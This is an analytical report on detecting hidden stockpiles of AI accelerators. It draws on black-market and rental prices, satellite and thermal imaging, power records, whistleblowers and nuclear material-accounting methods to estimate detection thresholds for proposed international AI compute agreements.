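Sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for an eight-chip H200 server in late October 2026, according to CNA, roughly triple the price a year earlier. Arpu had earlier reported a price of around $250,000, only modestly above the world price.

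About 600,000 H200s, enough for 75,000 such servers, were in Hong Kong when the price reached that level. The price depends on demand and on how many chips can reach buyers, so chips that cannot cross the border do little to lower it. Asking prices in Shenzhen might have been much the same if the Hong Kong stock had belonged to one speculator, twenty internet companies or Nvidia, or had not existed at all. Mint reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress said in November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. That halt could push the price up further without anyone hoarding.

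At $900,000 a server, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $68 billion if their owner could move them across the border, compared with $15 billion to $19 billion at 2024 prices. No owner could sell all of them for that much, because such a large sale would lower the price. Even so, a holder who expects the border to stay closed has a reason to sell small quantities through unofficial routes, and CNA's sources said small quantities had entered that way.

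B300 prices rose even faster. Reuters put an eight-chip server at around $1 million in China in April 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the US government announced its new rule on remote access. By 25 November the price in Shenzhen had reached $3.4 million, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Most of the increase therefore came before the announcement, though buyers may have expected the rule.

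In the United States the same server costs $500,000 to $600,000. The price difference shows that the export controls are limiting supply to China, since cheap and plentiful smuggling would have narrowed it. It can't show whether the chips that get through go to a few large buyers or hundreds of small ones.

### Rental prices

A company with spare capacity can rent it out without selling any chips. These chips are usually installed and running rather than sitting idle, but a sudden increase in rental offers can reveal a concentrated holding that few people knew about. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents in a country that supposedly cannot buy the chips suggest that a fair number are there, although weak demand or subsidies could also lower rents.

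Comparing rents with purchase prices gives a further clue. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, put the rent of a B300 at $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026. A server with eight of them would earn about $504,000 a year if rented continuously. An American buyer therefore pays little more than one year's rent for a server, while a buyer in Shenzhen paying $3 million pays about six years' worth. A buyer willing to pay that much either cannot rent abroad or has a strong reason to keep the hardware under its own control. Either kind of buyer may be using the hardware immediately, but a buyer building a reserve would also want that control.

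### The B300 sales of November 2026

The rule on remote access disrupted companies that had bought chips to rent to Chinese customers. After the announcement on 16 November, sellers put unusually large numbers of Nvidia GPUs on the market, three people told CNBC. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* relays that the offers included deals for thousands of B300s. One of the three, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had told his company that it was selling because of the rule. The other two, who spoke anonymously, said the chips had apparently been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies.

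Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that cloud companies in the Asia-Pacific region that sold to Chinese firms also had excess capacity in running data centres and were seeking US customers for it. He would not name the sellers or the buyers. On the start-up's index, the B300's rent fell 7% between the end of October, when it was $7.72 an hour, and 24 November.

The fall is weak evidence that the rule released a large stock. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Jain said rents were already falling in October, before the rule. Even after the fall, rents were 58% higher than a year earlier. Supply-chain sources told the newspaper China Times that new B300 orders would take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which does not suggest a glut. Jain's company also hopes to profit from trade in computing capacity, and its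 index is the only published measure of this fall.

The hardware sales are more informative because they involve specific chips, but many of those chips may never have belonged to a data centre. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* suggests that some chip sellers had to find new customers because the original buyers could no longer rent to Chinese companies. A distributor whose customer withdraws is left with ordinary unsold stock, perhaps only a few weeks old. Before the rule, Nvidia had also told customers that it would not supply companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, so some customers may already have been changing their plans.

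The shock therefore revealed chips whose use outsiders had not known about, but not who owned them. It also missed chips that their holders did not want to sell. A buyer who had stockpiled chips for fear of new restrictions would have had good reason to keep them, since the rule made replacements harder to get.

Investigators could separate old stock from recent deliveries if the sellers disclosed serial numbers. Nvidia or the server assemblers could match the numbers to shipping dates, as Gigabyte did for the rack in Shanghai. A server shipped in spring and still unused in November would have been idle for more than half a year, while one shipped in early November may be unused because its buyer backed out while it was in transit.

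## Can satellites, power records or heat reveal stored or running chips?

A holder who never sells or rents out chips leaves no trace on the resale market, but the chips still have to be kept somewhere. Running chips draw electricity day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the building has to remove. Outsiders can sometimes detect the power use and the heat. Stored chips draw no power and give off no heat, so the only physical evidence is the space they take up.

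### The space a stockpile needs

At 72 GPUs to a rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,390 racks. If each rack is 0.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep, a common size for data-centre cabinets, the racks cover about 1,000 square metres. Packaging and aisles for forklifts might triple that. The whole stock would then take up about a sixth of the floor space in a large warehouse of 18,500 square metres (200,000 square feet).

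Amazon's stored racks could take up several times as much space. Its planned spending of $3 billion a month would buy roughly 60,000 GPUs, or 830 racks. On the same assumptions, six months of deliveries would take up about 10,800 square metres, which would still leave much of that one warehouse empty.

A warehouse of stored GPUs looks like any other from above. At 15 racks to a lorry, 100,000 GPUs would arrive in fewer than 100 loads, which would not stand out at a busy depot.

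Chips can also sit unused inside a working data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers unreported chips that an operator keeps at a declared site. Stored chips add nothing to the site's heat or electricity use, so it would look normal from outside.

### How running chips show themselves

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units stand beside the building or on its roof and look like rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the grid usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China it is often inside a building, but the cables coming out are still visible.

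The search for a data centre usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. For example, Epoch learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a New York Times report. Its researchers searched images of Madison County, found buildings on freshly cleared land, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres near one of Meta's. These methods work best for companies that attract press coverage and repeat their designs, so a holder with a single unpublicised site in an unfamiliar style would be harder to find.

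Cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site can support. Epoch estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch had another reference figure, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that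 size.

Estimating computing capacity from power also requires knowing the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has a large number of running chips held outside the frontier labs, has 170 megawatts of power for computing and about 81,000 H100e, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. For Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, Epoch AI gives 824 megawatts and just over a million H100e, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Someone who estimated Horinger's power from its cooling equipment but assumed it used Abilene's chips would put its capacity at 210,000 H100e, more than two and a half times Epoch's estimate.

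Analysts can estimate how much hardware a site could run from its cooling equipment, and can tell whether it is running from the heat it gives off. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started operating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres.

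Satellites can take thermal images too. SatVu (2025) released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows cooling systems and substations at a site in Rockdale, Texas. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company says that it can capture activity by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. These claims come from the company selling the images. The method's main weakness is that heat shows that a building is using a lot of electricity but not what it is using it for. The Rockdale site, for example, also mines bitcoin.

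Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's demand as high, continuous and nearly flat, whereas power use in most commercial buildings varies greatly over the day. But bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Utilities hold the records, so a foreign government would usually need their cooperation to see them.

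Power records also would not reveal a modest number of idle chips in a running site. According to Epoch AI, idle time and maintenance typically keep data centres' average power use at 60–80% of capacity. An operator could therefore leave a tenth of its chips switched off without its power use looking unusual.

### Where satellite searches stop working

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images, is the best public test of how small a site satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

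The result only roughly supports a limit near 10 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might have found a site of 6 megawatts. There were also only four misses, and a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the number of larger sites, so we cannot tell how reliable the perfect score is. If there were 30, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence. They also do not report a false alarm rate. If a program found every data centre but also flagged thousands of hospitals, investigators would have a very long list to check.

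According to Koopmanschap and Barten, detection should get harder as sites shrink. A facility of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

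A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket. About 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

| Size of facility | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus bitcoin mines and heavy industry |
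| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, plus millions of other US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten set the range for the middle row using data-centre counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Pilz and Heim warned that their count of sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low, because it missed Chinese facilities and some that companies run for themselves. Companies have also built many large sites since then.

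The detection limit depends on a site's power, so the computing capacity that can go undetected varies with the chip. At Abilene's ratio, 10 megawatts supports about 12,000 H100e, but at Horinger's it supports fewer than 5,000. As chips become more efficient, a site just too small to find will contain more computing capacity.

Some larger sites are hard to recognise too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. If each chip and its share of the other equipment used 500 watts, 20,000 chips would need 10 megawatts. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

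Combining methods helps because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. If satellites missed 30% of sites and power records missed half, together they would miss only 15%, assuming their errors were unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, but both are less likely to detect sites that use less power, so the combined miss rate for small sites would be higher than this calculation gives.

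Other sensors are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be near the building, though they may help with underground sites. Internet traffic reveals little, because most of the data chips exchange during training stays inside the data centre.

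### How much of the world's capacity has Epoch located?

Epoch AI's survey of large data centres has grown quickly. The first edition, in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts that at around 15% of the world total, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. By September 2026 the survey covered 86 sites and 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now covers 99 sites, and the latest estimate of its share, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI bases that estimate on the computing capacity that chip designers have sold.

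The missing half is mostly due to where Epoch has looked. Epoch prioritises the largest sites, started with the United States and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity. A site absent from the survey may still be well known locally and covered in the local newspaper.

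In principle, researchers could use this survey to estimate a company's idle chips by subtracting the number running in its data centres from the number it owns. But the interval of 30% to 79% means that 21% to 70% of the world's capacity is at sites Epoch has not located, so a stockpile of a few per cent would be too small to detect. Epoch also derives its estimate of xAI's chip holdings, and part of its estimate of Amazon's, from those companies' data centres, so the two numbers being subtracted would not be independent.

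Distributed training also makes large sites less important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. Each cluster, if built from H100s, would draw 5 to 7 megawatts, below the size at which satellites have reliably found data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of trying to find secret data centres later. This would also cover chips in storage, but it would be less useful for the millions of chips already sold.

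### Checking an explanation from above

Satellite images can help check a holder's reason for storing chips in a warehouse, though they can't show what is inside. Suppose a company says it is storing 50,000 GPUs until a building in Texas is ready. Images taken over several months would show whether contractors had finished the roof, installed the cooling units and connected a substation. Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to establish that Microsoft had paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. A company storing chips meant for that phase would have had an innocent reason to do so.

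Thermal images could show whether a finished site was in use. If it had cooling and a grid connection but remained cold for six months, the claim that the chips were waiting for power would look much weaker, though the building might still lack networking equipment, or the utility might not yet be supplying power through the completed substation. Applications for local air-quality permits can provide more evidence, since they list backup generators and often include building plans and the owner's name. But construction plans change, and many places do not publish their permits.

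The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely compares satellite images with what states have told it and uses the images to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The agency therefore often knows which site to examine, an advantage that someone searching a whole country for accelerators would not have.

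### What people can reveal

People are a better source than sensors for information about chips in storage. The reports on Amazon's racks, the H200s in Hong Kong and the Chinese H20 purchases all depended on insiders or leaked documents. A warehouse manager, freight forwarder or insurer may know that a shipment has arrived and roughly what it is worth, and someone in the buyer's finance department may know why it has not moved.

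Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent. These methods can test many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. However, Scher and Thiergart assume an international agreement that hidden chips would violate. Most stockpiles are lawful, so an employee who knows about one has no wrongdoing to report, and may have signed a contract that forbids discussing it. If the law required companies to declare large holdings, failing to declare one would be an offence that employees could report.

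Hidden chips are also more likely to be exposed when more people know about them. If each person independently had a 2% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is 10% for a group of five and 87% for a group of 100. Building and running a large data centre involves hundreds of people, but a few can look after crated chips in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly point out that small data centres employ fewer people and attract less attention.

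Suppliers may notice a hidden data centre even if its staff say nothing, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents. An order for large chillers from a company with no known site would be worth investigating. A warehouse storing chips needs none of this equipment, so only the companies that sold, carried or insured the chips would have any record of them.

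Tips can also be wrong, incomplete or self-interested, and headline writers can misread them, as they did with Amazon's emails. A rival might exaggerate a competitor's stockpile to prompt an investigation. But even a poor tip can give investigators an address, which a satellite search lacks, and an inspector who gets inside can count the crates.

### Concealment and secret intelligence

Deliberate concealment lowers the chance of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think a facility at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

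Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research. An agency could combine sharper and more frequent satellite images with intercepted messages and informants, and might get electricity records that a think tank could not. Governments can therefore probably find some running sites well below 10 megawatts, though no public evidence shows how far below.

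That advantage would be smaller for stored chips, because a sharper image of a warehouse roof still doesn't show the crates underneath. An agency would have to rely on informants and intercepted messages, which work best when it already has a suspect. Even identifying a suspect and visiting its site may not be enough to locate the chips. More than two years after a US official saw boxed equipment at a Megaspeed site, the US government had not said publicly where the company's missing chips were.

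## How large must a hidden stock be before it can be detected?

All the methods for finding hidden chips work better on large stocks than on small ones. They are easier to compare by detection threshold, which is the smallest stock a method finds with a stated probability and a stated rate of false alarms. An observer who flagged every warehouse in a country would find every stockpile in them, however small, but nearly all the flags would be wrong. A claim that a method "can detect 10,000 chips" therefore means little without the method's probability of detection and its rate of false alarms.

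Nobody has published both rates for any method of finding AI accelerators. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades and have had to decide how much missing plutonium they need to detect, how soon, and with what certainty.

### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, because it needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon.

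Some critics consider these amounts too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton weapon needs 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the maker's skill.

The IAEA also sets a deadline for detecting a loss. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into a bomb component in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary lists standard detection goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals only loosely match the estimates, so a state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly check could finish the component about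 three weeks before the next one.

To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use the material balance equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The same equation works for chips. Suppose a distributor starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 90,000, ships 85,000 and counts 14,000 at the end. According to its records, it should have 15,000, so 1,000 are unaccounted for.

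For things that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the missing amount should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. For powders and liquids it is rarely zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The IAEA therefore compares the missing amount with its standard error, which measures how far the result typically differs from the true value. It expects a standard error of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% at a separate waste store.

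At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

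### From measurement error to a threshold

The detection threshold depends on the standard error, σ. Even if nothing is missing, the measured gap will vary around zero. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the gap will exceed 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so an observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate sets the alarm at that level.

Now suppose that someone really has removed *G* chips. The measured gap varies around *G* instead of zero. If *G* were exactly 1.645σ, half the results would fall below the alarm level and the observer would miss the loss half the time. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, *G* has to be a further 1.645σ above the alarm level:

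*G* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* similarly describes material accounting as an attempt to spot a shift in a distribution, which is difficult when the shift is small compared with the standard deviation.

If the distributor's account of 100,000 chips has a standard error of 1%, σ is 1,000 chips and the threshold is about 3,300. The 1,000 chips missing in the earlier example would set off the alarm only about a quarter of the time. Epoch puts the world total at about 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If we assume a standard error of 5%, σ is about 1 million H100e and the threshold is about 3.3 million.

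| Chance of detection | False-alarm rate | Multiple of σ | Gap in the world total (H100e) | Gap in one seller's account (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 1.7 million | 1,600 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 3.0 million | 2,900 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 3.3 million | 3,300 |
| 95% | 1% | 3.97 | 4.0 million | 4,000 |

The world threshold is about as large as the entire 3.36 million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to "other" owners. An observer would also need to estimate those owners' normal holdings before calling any of that stock missing, and the error in that estimate would raise the threshold further.

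The assumed 5% may also be too low. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales have an upper bound about twice the lower bound, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 20% for each estimate. Reducing the error in the total to 5% by averaging would require about 18 estimates of similar size with unrelated errors. There are far fewer than that, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's chips.

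The detection threshold rises as the world's stock grows, even if the percentage error stays constant. If designers sell another 25 million H100e in 2026, a 5% error in the new total would put the threshold at about 7.4 million.

Accounts for a single company can reveal much smaller hidden stocks, as Megaspeed's case illustrates. Bloomberg found a gap of about 50,000 GPUs in recorded imports of at least 136,000. Random miscounting is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time unless the comparison's standard error exceeded 30,000 GPUs, or 22% of the imports. But the calculation cannot rule out other innocent explanations, such as an unvisited warehouse or a lawful resale, because they are not random errors.

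### Errors that accounts share

One seller's account is much more sensitive than a world total, so an obvious remedy is to add up the accounts from every seller. How well this works depends on whether the sellers make the same mistakes.

If 100 sellers each handle 100,000 chips, each seller's account might have a standard error of 1,000 chips. When these errors are unrelated, they partly cancel because some accounts are too high and others too low. The combined error grows with the square root of the number of sellers, to 10,000 chips, so the detection threshold for all 10 million chips is about 33,000. But if every seller makes the same mistake, such as counting returned chips as sold, the errors add up to 100,000 chips and the threshold rises to about 330,000.

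Intermediate cases are closer to the bad one than might be expected. For *n* accounts with the same standard error σ and a correlation ρ between each pair:

combined error = σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors in 100 accounts have a correlation of only 0.1, the combined error is about 33,000 chips. The detection threshold is then about 109,000 chips, more than three times the threshold for unrelated errors.

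The IAEA similarly separates random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which do not. Epoch's chip accounts could have many systematic errors. For example, if its average H100 price is wrong, its estimates will be wrong for every customer who bought one.

Shared errors can also make a comparison more accurate, because subtraction removes some of them. For example, assuming too high a price lowers the estimates of both Nvidia's total sales and its known customers' purchases. The world threshold of 3.3 million is calculated as if the 15.7 million H100e traced to named companies were exact. If that figure also had a 5% error, the threshold would rise to 4.2 million if the error were unrelated to the error in the total, or fall to about 740,000 if the two were perfectly correlated. The true threshold depends on how much of the error comes from prices,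 which affect both figures, and how much comes from the customers' estimated shares, which affect only the traced figure.

Combining accounts also helps detect a buyer who takes a little from each of many sellers. If 1,000 chips are missing from each of ten accounts, each account has about a 26% chance of triggering the alarm. Together, the ten accounts show a gap of 10,000 with a standard error of about 3,200, which triggers the alarm 94% of the time. But if the sellers share the same error, the combined account is no better at detecting the gap than a single one.

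### Iraq before 1991

A low detection threshold helps only with material that appears in the accounts, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities before the Gulf War, and that its reports had not indicated any significant diversion. He said Iraq had been trying to develop nuclear weapons despite the inspections (Hansard, 1991).

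IAEA inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, which could not establish whether they were complete (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). For the first 20 years of comprehensive inspection agreements, the agency concentrated on declared material and assessed each facility separately. It looked for undeclared production at declared sites but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. More accurate measurements at the declared sites would have done little to reveal material hidden elsewhere.

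Inspectors learned much more after the war, when the ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave them powers that ordinary inspection agreements do not. A participant interviewed by PNNL, an American national laboratory, called these "dream conditions for verification". In 1997, the agency adopted a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it.

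A chip agreement could repeat the earlier mistake. Inspectors might count every accelerator in every declared data centre and find nothing wrong while a holder kept 50,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. If those chips came from a seller that kept good accounts, the accounts could show that the chips had left for an unknown destination. If they came through brokers who kept no records, no balance would include them, and inspectors would have no detection threshold to calculate.

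Chips sold before an agreement would be the hardest to account for. States that join the nuclear inspection system send the agency an initial report of all their nuclear material, which becomes the opening stock in later balances. If that report omits hidden material, every later balance can add up correctly and still leave it out. For chips, the opening stock would include millions of accelerators that have already passed through assemblers, distributors and resellers.

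### Why most flagged holders would be innocent

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it tests for is rare. Suppose that 1,000 organisations hold large numbers of chips and five of them are secretly building up a reserve. A test that catches 90% of the hoarders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag, on average, 4.5 hoarders and about 50 innocent holders. Only four or five of the roughly 54 flags will be right.

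Repeating the test adds false alarms. If investigators ran it every quarter, they would have about 200 to look into each year, or fewer if the same holders kept setting it off.

They could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm level, but would then miss more hoarders. With the same measurements, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would lower the detection rate from 90% to about 73%. The test would flag 3.6 hoarders and 10 innocent holders, so about a quarter of the holders it flagged would be hoarders.

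A second signal improves the results much more if it is independent of the first. If an independent second signal has the same error rates as the first, and investigators pursue only the holders that both signals flag, they would pursue about four hoarders and 2.5 innocent holders on average.

| Test | Holders flagged | Hoarders among them | Share of flags that are right | Hoarders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
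| One signal | 54 | 4.5 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Two independent signals | 6.5 | 4.05 | 62% | 0.95 |
| Two signals, with half of the innocent holders flagged again | 29 | 4.05 | 14% | 0.95 |

In the last row, both signals have the same innocent cause. A shortage of electricity delays chip installation and also fills warehouses, so many cloud companies that failed a test of one signal would also fail a test of the other. Unused space with working power would be a better second signal.

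Each flag multiplies the odds that a holder is hoarding by the test's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The initial odds are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. One flag raises them to about 1 to 11, and a second independent flag raises them to about 1.6 to 1. Odds of 1.6 to 1 are good reason to ask a company for its records, but too weak to support an accusation.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that there are five hoarders, and nobody knows the real number. With 50 hoarders among the 1,000 holders, almost half of the flags from a single signal would be right.

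### The limits in proposed agreements

Several proposed AI agreements set their limits far below what outsiders can detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two ordinary AI servers.

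Koopmanschap and Barten compare this with other proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for computing speeds above 10^17 operations a second and ban speeds above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the four limits range from about 100 to 100,000 H100s. Counting 8-bit operations instead would halve the number of chips.

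The time a stock of chips needs for a given training run is:

days = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × 86,400)

The table uses this formula with 40% of peak speed. The target is 10^24 operations, above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of larger sites.

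| Approximate size | Proposed rule | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Running site seen from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Scher and colleagues: no larger group outside monitored facilities | 5 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 H100s | Miotti and colleagues: licence | 10 months | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 1,000 H100s | Aguirre: licence | 1 month | Hard to tell from a hotel or supermarket |
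| 10,000 H100s | Miotti and colleagues: ban | 3 days | Near the 10-megawatt limit of satellite searches |
| 100,000 H100s | Aguirre: ban | 7 hours | Difficult to hide |

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given what chips can do. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the banned amount of training, and by then they would be badly out of date. But nobody could enforce the limit from outside, because the detection threshold is about 200 times larger for one seller's account, 600 times larger for satellites, and 200,000 times larger for the whole world.

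Scher and colleagues do not expect outside observation to be enough. They want governments to combine mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, intelligence, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. A low limit would still be useful under such a system, because employees could report violations too small for satellites to find.

The gap would matter more if small violations could add up to a large one. A thousand H100s could be split among 63 sites with no more than 16 chips each, although slow links between the sites would make training less efficient. An agreement would therefore also need to limit each owner's total number of chips, and inspectors would have to know which sites had the same owner.

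### What a given stock could do

A threshold for chips should be based on what they could be used for, as the significant quantity for plutonium is. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. By the formula above, 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 12 days. The 3,300 chips that could disappear from one seller's account would need about five weeks.

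How much 10,000 chips matter also depends on how much compute others have. Under an agreement that banned training above 10^24 operations, whoever held the chips could exceed the limit within days. Without such an agreement, they would hardly affect competition between the leading labs, because they are less than 1% of the 1.74 million H100e that Epoch estimates OpenAI used in December 2025. An official enforcing export controls might care about far fewer chips, since 72 AI servers were enough to prompt a seizure in Malaysia.

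The time between diversion and use sets the deadline for detection, as it does for nuclear material. If a holder needed five weeks to install 10,000 idle H100s and 12 days to train a model, observers would have about seven weeks. If the chips were already running, observers would have only the 12 days. Quarterly sales figures would usually arrive too late in either case. A much larger idle stock would give observers more time, because its owner would first have to find enough electricity.

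Any sensible threshold will fall over time as training requires less computing. According to Scher and colleagues, models trained with the same amount of computing become much more capable each year as algorithms and data improve. If the computing needed to train a model with a particular ability fell to a third each year, training that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after, well below the satellite limit.

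Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to reach its "enforcement breaking point", where a rule stops working, before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known data centres does. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, partly to stop the required amount of computing from falling. This would slow the decline if it worked, but it would probably be harder to check than a limit on training, because research needs even less equipment.

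### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike plutonium, chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a well-kept account of them should balance exactly. The 1% error in the distributor example would come from lost paperwork, returns and goods in transit, and better records could remove most of it. If a seller and its customers matched every serial number, even one missing chip would stand out.

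The size of the error is less certain for estimates of the world's chips than for nuclear measurements, and the formulas don't account for this. The IAEA can work out its typical errors by comparing many past measurements by plant operators with its inspectors' own. Epoch's researchers have to choose many of their ranges by judgement and can rarely test them against figures such as Jensen Huang's. A threshold of "3.3 million with 95% probability" is therefore only as reliable as the assumed 5% error.

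Inspectors looking for hidden nuclear work wipe surfaces for dust and can identify the type of uranium in a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Chips in a warehouse leave no comparable trace, and their owner can remove them overnight.

The amount that matters is also much less stable for chips than for plutonium. It changes with algorithms, hardware and the purpose of the rule. The physics of a plutonium weapon does not change, so the agency can use the same 8 kg for decades, even if critics think it should be lower. Chips also become outdated, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades.

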